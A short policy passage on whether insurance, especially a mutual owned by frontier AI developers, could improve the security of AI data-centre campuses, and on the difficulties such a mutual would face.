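Insurers have begun to present data-centre cover as a way to improve security. Tim Turner of the insurer Beazley wrote in December 2025 that insurance should become a "strategic enabler" that helps organisations protect their assets (Turner (2025), in *2026*). He offered no evidence that it had done so. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a similar case for AI in general in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, citing Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings.

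Trout's 2025 article proposes that governments require frontier AI developers to insure against specified catastrophes. The mandate would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would not let them use their own captive insurers to comply. It covers harm that developers might cause to others, and would not make them protect their campuses from attack. But a similar mutual for property could overcome some of the problems described above. It would bear the losses at every member's campus, so it would gain from security that protected neighbours and would have no reason to pay for security that only moved attacks from one member to another. Lakdawalla and Talley suggested a similar mutual public insurance pool for potential targets of terrorism in general.

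A mutual of this kind would have two serious difficulties. Its members would be competitors and might not want to show one another's engineers how they protect their most valuable sites. It would also insure little except frontier campuses, so one hostile government could cause losses at several members at once. The mutual would therefore have to buy much of its protection from the same reinsurers that already limit their losses from a single war.
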